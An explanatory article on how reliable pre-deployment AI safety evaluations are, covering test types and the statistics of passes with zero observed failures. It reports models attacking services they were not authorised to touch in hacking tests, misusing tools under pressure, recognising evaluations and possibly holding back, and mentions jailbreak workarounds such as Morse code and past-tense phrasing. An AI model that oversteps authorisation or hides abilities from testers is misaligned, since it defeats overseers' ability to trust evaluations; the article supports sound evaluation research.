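# Pre-deployment safety evaluations of AI models: how reliable they are across developers and what a pass shows

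## What a pre-deployment safety evaluation is and what passing one can mean

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model before release to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly when acting on its own, or helps people who try to misuse it. The models tested are general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which answer questions, write software and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

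Testers often look for a danger and do not find it. This outcome is a pass, which parts of the literature call a negative or null result. A model can also pass while showing some of the dangerous ability, as long as it stays below a threshold, the level at which the developer or institute has said it would act differently. A false pass is a pass by a model that does have the dangerous ability or behaviour. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from being unable to tell a false pass from a true one by the score alone.

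### What testers look for, and who does the testing

Developers largely agree on which dangers to test for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the large developers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and AI research that a model conducts by itself. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it. Testers work from a threat model, which describes the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. For example, if specialists believe that novices can't make a pathogen because they lack laboratory skill, the test measures whether the model can talk a novice through laboratory work.

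Evaluation methods vary widely in cost. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes question sets that software marks automatically, and agent tasks in which the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. It also covers red-teaming, where experts probe the model by hand, and uplift studies, which compare people working with the model against people who have only a search engine. An automated round takes a few days, while full red-teaming can take several weeks, so the institute escalates only when the quicker tests turn up something worrying or surprising. If a model wrongly passed the quicker tests, the evaluation would end early. The institute says it is still an open question how far these tests can substitute for the slower ones.

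Developers start testing a model before it is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests on several snapshots from training and a final judgment on the version about to be released. One snapshot was a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers want such a version because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Deployment also includes use within the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the results of alignment tests could block Astra's use by OpenAI's own staff.

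Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard, November 2026) described much the same arrangement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers also bring in government institutes and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), and its British counterpart are advisory, so they test and report but cannot block a release. The American scheme for testing models' hacking ability is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

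The meaning of a pass depends on how much the outside tester can see, which varies a great deal. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and on two of them it could run the model at high volume and read its written reasoning. It recorded little misbehaviour, but the reasoning often included remarks that this was a test. Apollo concluded, in a statement OpenAI published, that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

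Results reach the public mainly through system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on a system's development, evaluation and deployment. The developer writes the card, which often summarizes outside testers' findings. Institutes also publish some reports, though CAISSI has stopped releasing its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Cards can change after publication, so a citation of a pass should include the date of the version used. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after its release to state explicitly that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

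### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may know how to instruct somebody in making a biological weapon and still refrain. A pass on a capability evaluation is a claim that the model cannot give such instructions.

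Anthropic's biology tests, for example, use a lower threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 may well cross the lower threshold but does not cross the higher one, because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, and it made errors that only an expert would catch. Other evidence pointed the opposite way. In an exercise on defending a crop against an engineered fungus, graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of general biologists working with the model from those of plant specialists working with it. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the higher threshold on mixed evidence, and said it held that conclusion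 with some uncertainty.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do in a given situation without being pushed to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, including biases and value alignment. To report a pass is to claim that the model does not tend to behave in the way tested. To see whether GPT-6 Astra would cheat, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and placed a second copy of what the model was meant to find in the surrounding test equipment, which it was not authorized to attack. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after this copy in more than half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI added that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", since the test involved two planted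 services and one unusual kind of task.

The caution is justified because a model's tendencies depend on its situation. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated access to dangerous tools and tested how they behaved under pressure. OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, misused the tools in about 2 per cent of cases under standard conditions. When the test added pressure and removed the obvious signs of danger, misuse rates for such apparently safe models rose as high as 59 per cent.

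Safeguard evaluations test how well a model's protections (refusals, filters and monitoring) hold up against misuse. A pass means that nobody can easily make the model do harm, and the strength of that claim depends on what counts as "easily". In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes tactics based on its answers. The tester sets the number of attempts in advance, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so a pass at ten attempts is a weaker claim than a pass at a hundred. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the filters used in the finished product, so the result covers only one of several layers of protection.

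The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on evaluation types recommends testing for the upper limit of a capability before the developer adds guardrails, using every available tool, including further training. It recommends testing safeguards afterwards, and again whenever the developer changes them, trains the model further or connects a new tool. A pass on safeguards can therefore become outdated while the product keeps the same name.

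### Why finding a danger proves more than failing to find one

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task with some combination of prompt, tools and time. Even a thousand failures don't prove that it can't, because a method nobody has thought of yet might work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs observes only performance.

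*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who used the simple workaround of asking in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The same document concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The AI Security Institute had earlier judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

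The asymmetry has exceptions. A single success may be luck, and graders make mistakes. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking in one of its virology tests can accept designs that would never yield a working virus and reject approaches that might. In tests of a model's propensities, one bad act shows that such acts happen but is little evidence of how often. Many trials (independent runs of the test) without a bad act put an upper bound on the rate in that situation. A single successful attack on a safeguard may be all that matters, because other attackers can copy it.

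Many arguments for releasing a model take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these cases often assume that a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker precursors before a dangerous capability appears. Test scores alone do not establish either assumption. The first depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and the second on how capabilities develop from one model to the next.

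### Two imaginary models

Two thought experiments show how much the interpretation of a test result depends on assumptions like these. Neither is meant to describe a real system.

A look-up table containing only the questions from a test of biological weapons knowledge, with an expert answer to each, would get every item right. Testers would report a dangerous model, even though the table could not answer any question outside the test. The same table could also pass a safeguard test by storing a refusal for each item, without being able to recognize any other harmful request.

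A model that can design a weapon could still pass a safety evaluation if it detected the test questions and routed them to a component that lacks the relevant knowledge. The testers would see no sign of the ability on any item and record a pass, but the model would retain its full ability in ordinary use.

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot exclude either case. Real models are very probably not built like the table, but ruling out either case relies on beliefs about how training works and how learned behaviour extends to new questions. People with different beliefs will interpret the same pass differently. Car crash tests also generalise from a few cars and a few walls, but engineers have well-tested physics and a long accident record to support that step. Evaluators of AI models have much less of either, so they have reason to write down their assumptions and test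 them where possible.

Fresh questions easily expose the look-up table, so it helps to keep test items private. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. Its head of policy noted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests. Fresh questions don't help with the second imaginary model if it recognises those as a test too. Evidence against it has to come from tests that look like ordinary use, or from inspecting the model's inner workings. Some existing models show a milder form of this behaviour, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become more common.

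### From a score to a decision

A pass raises three questions that must be answered separately: whether the measurement is accurate, whether the result holds in real use and for other models, and whether it justifies a decision.

Accuracy is about whether a test gives the right result for a particular model. It depends on whether the model tried, whether the marking worked, and whether the test measures what it is named after. Sometimes nobody can tell. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning it was too easy to show differences between strong models, and the people the model had to sway were simulated. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, which is neither a pass nor a finding of danger.

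Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, calls this the evaluation gap. It applies the finding to both capabilities and propensities, and gives three causes. First, many tests do not measure what they claim to. A multiple-choice format, for example, can let a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Second, even a sound score predicts behaviour in use poorly. In one study, models trained to sound warm scored almost the same as ordinary models on developers' usual benchmarks, but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every way a model can fail. For example, putting a harmful request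 into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training.

Test results can mislead in both directions. Bengio and colleagues observe that scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, since real tasks are messier than test items. They also warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, which means that a pass may understate a model's danger. Their evidence ends in December 2025, but the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 gives a newer example. The model never took the bait OpenAI planted in its own test. The UK institute then tested it in a simulation of a hard hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Nobody could have predicted this from OpenAI's result, although the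 institute's result is also open to doubt because it could not tell how far the model acted this way because it suspected a simulation.

Whether a result justifies a decision depends on matters outside the test, such as who will get access, what protections surround the model and how bad an error would be. A developer can release a model that didn't pass or restrict one that did, as two releases from September 2026 show. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections after it reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology skills even though the model passed on the higher of the company's two weapons thresholds.

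## Calculating what zero observed failures shows

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. The model may never fail, or it may fail once in every few hundred requests and, by chance, not have failed in this test. Elementary statistics gives an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. A failure here is any trial in which the model does the dangerous thing, even if it does so by succeeding at a task such as designing a weapon. A clean run is a set of trials with no failures.

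### The upper bound after a clean run

If a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

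upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174 requests. That result is therefore compatible with about 5,700 failures in a million comparable requests. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, and test prompts often differ from real use.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. With 10 trials the rule gives 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26. With 520 trials the two differ by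 less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The same equation gives the number of trials to plan for. A tester picks the failure rate that would matter and solves for the number of trials at which a model with that rate has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run in 520 trials | Chance of a clean run in 2,100 trials | Trials needed to keep the chance below 5% |
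|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

These figures come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which also compares them with the sizes of eight public test suites. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. None has enough to show a rate below 0.1 per cent, and the longest, at 2,100 items, is a multiple-choice knowledge test that does not try to draw out harmful answers. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes even more trials. If the old model fails 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 trials on each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

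The 95 per cent bound describes the test: if the true failure rate were any higher than the bound, fewer than one such test in twenty would show no failures. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies below the bound, though people often read it that way. A probability for the rate itself requires a prior, meaning a view of the model held before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that testers should put what they know into that prior, because priors meant to be neutral can conflict with one another. After 0 failures in 520 trials, a flat prior gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 522, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1 in 1,042. The paper also warns against using the upper bound as a best estimate in later calculations. Someone who does this for several risks, to be careful,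 may end up spending effort on the wrong one.

### How far a clean run should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result helps to decide whether a model is dangerous or acceptable. Suppose a dangerous model would fail 0.1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one half as often. The chance of 520 trials without a failure is 59 per cent for the dangerous model and 77 per cent for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Somebody who thought the two equally likely before the test should now lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

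In general the ratio is [(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n. When both rates are tiny, either model will almost certainly produce a clean run, so the ratio approaches 1, which is no evidence at all. With the same 520 trials and rates ten times lower, it is 0.97. Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to shift the odds by a given factor, always assuming that the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one:

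| Failure rate of the dangerous model | Trials to halve the odds of danger | Trials to cut them to a tenth | Trials to cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column a tester needs depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, seeing no failures cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous once the dangerous rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that evaluators of such rare harms stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper does not claim that biological or chemical weapons fall in this range, because nobody has measured the rates well.

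Stricter marking partly solves this problem. If markers also count borderline answers, or the early steps of a dangerous procedure, as failures, the failure rate rises and fewer trials are needed. But a pass is then evidence about borderline answers, and it is evidence about catastrophic ones only if the two are correlated.

A clean benchmark run is stronger evidence of safety when the harm is common, and Kaur finds that it can then carry more evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials, the two are equally informative at a dangerous rate of 0.13 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, a clean run divides the odds of danger by 1.7, while one failure multiplies them by 1.2.

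Kaur's example uses a dangerous failure rate of 1 per cent, at which a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. This is easy to misread, because here a single failure also counts in the model's favour. In 520 trials, a dangerous model should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. It cuts the odds of danger about sevenfold, and a clean run cuts them about fourteenfold. The dangerous rate must be between roughly 0.13 and 0.27 per cent for a single failure to count against the model and a clean run to outweigh it.

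The comparison also applies only to questions about rates. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one reproduced success is stronger evidence than any number of trials without one.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the results depend on its assumptions. The failure rates are assumptions drawn from sparse published estimates. The factor of two between dangerous and acceptable models is also an assumption, and about half as many trials would be enough if an acceptable model never failed. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that every trial is independent of the others, which is rarely true in real test suites.

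### Counting independent trials

Test suites often consist of variants generated from a few dozen templates. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others from the same template, so the twenty-fifth variant adds less information than the first. In the extreme case, where a model refuses either all variants of a template or none, 520 prompts with 25 variants per template amount to about 21 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 13 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent.

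Real suites lie in between. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of about 153.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 153 into the exact formula, which would give a bound of 1.9 per cent. The formula requires a count of independent trials, and the effective sample size is not a count. The design effect measures how much clustering widens the uncertainty of an estimated average, but the chance of observing no failures depends on how failure rates vary between families. A beta-binomial model accounts for this variation by giving each family its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution.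 For the figures above, it gives a bound of about 1.2 per cent. Ignoring the clustering makes the pass look about twice as strong as it is, while using the effective sample size in the exact formula makes it look too weak. Kaur recommends publishing the exact bound calculated from the raw count alongside a bound that models the clustering.

However, a tester can't estimate the correlation between failures from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. The tester can instead estimate it on a model that sometimes fails, such as an earlier version, and assume that it also holds for the new model.

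Repeated sampling raises the same problem. Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2 gave results for 328 harmful prompts, of which 4 drew a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases about half the samples failed, so failures clearly clustered. The rate per response is the one that matters for release, because users receive responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate it. Kaur looked at nine such developer reports and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

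Red-teaming produces the largest overcounts of trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. If five experts make a hundred attempts each and none breaks the model, counting 500 trials would put the failure rate below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But there were only five trials, so at the same confidence level the result shows only that such a campaign succeeds less than 45 per cent of the time.

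### Detection rates and positive controls

Five campaigns can still be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts, because skilled attackers find weaknesses that fixed prompts miss. A test's value depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, which Kaur calls discrimination.

A red-teaming campaign might find the danger in 90 per cent of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. At the failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent used earlier, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to lower the probability by the same amount.

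Now suppose the campaign still catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also raises an alarm on 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because the markers count any answer that names a pathogen. One clean campaign then gives a ratio of 0.67, which lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50 to 40 per cent. Five in a row lower it to 12 per cent, which is still higher than after a single clean campaign of the first kind. If the alarm rates for dangerous and acceptable models were equal, clean campaigns would provide no evidence of safety, however many were run. A developer who reports only that its red team breaks 90 per cent of vulnerable models has left out how often it raises an alarm on acceptable ones, which readers need to know to interpret a clean campaign.

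The rates in this example are invented, and Kaur says the paper's rates are too. In a real evaluation, the tester has to measure them with a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability. The tester runs the control through exactly the same test and records how often the test detects the ability. If the control passes too, the test doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Developers often already have a suitable control, such as a version without safety training, but according to Kaur they almost never publish its detection rate.

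The detection rate measured on a control has its own sampling error. If a test catches the control in five runs out of five, the true rate might still be as low as 55 per cent, by the same formula as before with successes and failures swapped. At that rate, and with false alarms at 10 per cent, one clean campaign halves the odds of danger instead of cutting them ninefold. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. When none is available, the tester can make the cautious assumption that the rate is high. A control also helps only if the new model behaves under test as the control did. If the new model recognises the test and holds back, the measured detection rate is too high for that model, and a pass is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

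### Stopping early and testing many abilities

Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But ordinary statistical tests assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. A tester who recalculates after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will eventually get one, whatever the model's true failure rate.

Checking results during a test does not invalidate the bound if the tester accepts only a run with no failures. The bound can fall below the true failure rate only if the model goes long enough without failing, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time however often the tester checks. The bound becomes unreliable if the tester continues after a failure until the observed failure rate looks low enough, or starts again with new prompts and reports only the clean run. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 40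 per cent chance of producing at least one clean run in ten attempts of 299 trials each.

Accepting only clean runs can also mean rejecting a model that is safe enough. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which the tester might consider acceptable, would fail a 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. Sequential tests allow for the occasional failure. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formulas for the classic sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at the acceptable failure rate than at the dangerous one, and stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit.

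A sequential test might treat a failure rate of 1 per cent as dangerous and 0.1 per cent as acceptable, with a 5 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model and a 5 per cent chance of failing an acceptable one. A model then passes if its score reaches +2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. Each clean trial adds 0.009 to the score and each failure subtracts 2.3. A model with no failures passes after 326 trials, one with a single failure needs about 580, and one with two failures in about the first 180 trials fails the test. A conventional test that tolerates two failures and protects at least as well against both errors takes 628 trials. The sequential test averages about 390 when the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent.

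Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They found that a sequential test needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited passes rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. If a model never succeeds in 50 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is still 5.8 per cent, so the result can't support a claim that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

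Testing many abilities adds another source of false passes. If a model has 20 dangerous abilities, each just at the threshold, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of missing the ability it tests for, the chance of at least one false pass is 64 per cent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two standard corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 20 abilities and a threshold of 1 per cent, it raises the clean run needed for each ability from 299 trials to 597. The Simes correction is less demanding when several of the results are strong. A developer needs such a correction when it reports a list of separate passes and readers may rely on any one of them. It does not need one to claim only that the model has none of the 20 abilities, provided that claim requires every test to be clean, because a model with any of the abilities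 would pass the test for that ability at most 5 per cent of the time.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has built optstop, a tool for stopping evaluations early, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). It estimates the model's success rate as results come in and stops testing when the range of plausible values is narrow enough, by default five percentage points, or when further trials have stopped narrowing it. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, optstop would have cut the number of planned trials by between 57 and 97 per cent, and the scores barely changed.

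A tester can learn little about passes from those savings. When a model keeps failing at a dangerous task, the range narrows quickly around zero, and the tool could stop just before a rare success. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a shorter account of the tool, points out that finding one such success can be the whole point of the test. To reduce this risk, optstop requires a range five times narrower once the estimated success rate drops below 1 per cent. This stricter rule never applied in the nine settings, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Pilditch tested the rule separately.

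Even with the guard, a range one percentage point wide that starts at zero allows a success rate of nearly 1 per cent. The statistical model also cannot represent a success rate below 0.25 per cent on any question, a limit built in for numerical stability. In simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so about 80 per cent of the time, and Pilditch expects them to miss it more often when the rate is near zero. The method also assumes that questions come in random order, a setting that testers using the institute's own software must switch on. Optstop is a sensible way to save computing on ordinary scores, but a tester who wants to certify that a danger is rare should set the number of trials from the table of false passes.

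Other methods stay valid whenever the tester stops, but they need more trials. The bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) holds at every point in the test, with or without failures. Getting it below 1 per cent, however, would take about 32,000 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for the simple formula, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

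*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the model. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets some of it that the model will do badly on a group of cases where it looks weak. If the model has no weak group, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the auditor has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning one unit into twenty. Reaching twenty is therefore good evidence of a weakness, however the auditor chose the cases and whenever they stopped betting.

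Passing the model is a separate bet, against the auditor's claim to be able to find a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully settle this bet early, since the next case might expose a weakness. The auditor must commit to a number of cases and test them all before passing the model. Even then, the pass means only that this auditor did not find a weakness. It applies to the model in general if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists.

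Their experiments show how much this condition matters. They planted a weakness in chemistry questions and compared several auditors. Auditors with a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the model. Those passes accurately reported what the audits had found, even though the model was flawed. An auditor who already knew where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it. When there was no weakness, the better auditors took longer to grant a pass. The experiments covered only low accuracy on groups making up at least 5 per cent of cases, so the method has not been tested on failures nearly as rare as one in a million requests.

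### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Popular models answer billions of requests a day, while a typical test set contains only hundreds or thousands of them. Deliberately searching for bad behaviour finds more of it than random sampling does, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Several groups have tried to estimate the rates of failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

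One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester draws more of the cases likely to go wrong and then corrects for having done so. If a case is a thousand times more common in the test than in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used this to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that random sampling would probably never have produced them. It also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and edits the model's answer step by step towards unusual outcomes, such as text that is very hard to read. The correction works only if the search reaches the kinds of cases where failures occur. If it misses one, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the result.

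*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the main attempt to forecast dangerous behaviour at the scale of real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues start from the fact that a test with no failures doesn't show how likely each prompt was to produce one. Two prompts may both have drawn a refusal, though one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. They measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

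They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory predicts that, for many kinds of data, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest one in a hundred has a 1-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer and the riskiest one in a thousand has a 1-in-10,000 chance, so the logarithm has shrunk by a third. Two more tenfold increases would put the riskiest prompt in 100,000 at a chance of about 1.7 per cent, even though the 1,000-prompt test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values.

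They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true probability for the riskiest prompt in 86 per cent of cases. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 per cent could then mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, but the zero-failure bound gives no estimate for the riskiest prompt. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

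The experiments support some of the method's assumptions better than others. The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test, and the experiments support this well for sets up to a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion, however, means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Most of the experiments tracked one exact sentence or keyword, which misses harmful answers worded differently. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term, and its forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the riskiest prompt would elicit such an answer more than half the time.

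Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the simulated real prompts from the same source, so they did not test the assumption that matters most for misuse, which is that test prompts resemble real ones. Real attackers change tactics when refused and share whatever works. The method would also fail on a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on dangerous behaviour, if no test prompt came close to the phrase, because the ten highest values would not reflect it. The forecasts are therefore most useful for predicting what happens when ordinary users make many similar requests. Even then, a developer needs either the model's output probabilities or the budget for hundreds of samples per prompt, and few testers could afford that many samples of an agent task that runs for hours.

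## Checking that a test suite measures what it claims

Every bound on a failure rate assumes that the grading is correct and that the tasks test the danger in question. If a grader overlooks harmful answers, or a broken tool stops the model before it reaches the hard part of a task, extra trials only make a wrong result look more certain. A tester can start by checking reliability, which is whether the score stays about the same across runs, wordings and graders. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to, needs separate checks because a test can give the same wrong result every time. Testers can then read the logs of individual runs to see why the model succeeded or failed.

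### Error bars and paired comparisons

A benchmark score is an estimate, since another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate this uncertainty by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

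Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 25 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task, and a new model solves 20 out of 100. The standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 to 28 per cent, so the model's true rate may be above the threshold even though its score is below it. If the model still solved 20 per cent, the suite would need about 250 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 25 per cent.

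Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, and part arises because the model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs of each task reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce the error further, the tester needs more tasks, and they must differ from one another. Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that the spread of scores on a 100-problem maths test grew from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from 10 templates instead of 100.

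Miller advises against removing the inconsistency by lowering the temperature, because doing so changes what the test measures. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. In one of the paper's examples, lowering it is enough to raise the average score from 67 to 75 per cent. Lowering the temperature can also hide dangerous answers. A model that answers a yes-or-no question dangerously one time in ten will pass at temperature zero, because it will always give the likelier, harmless answer.

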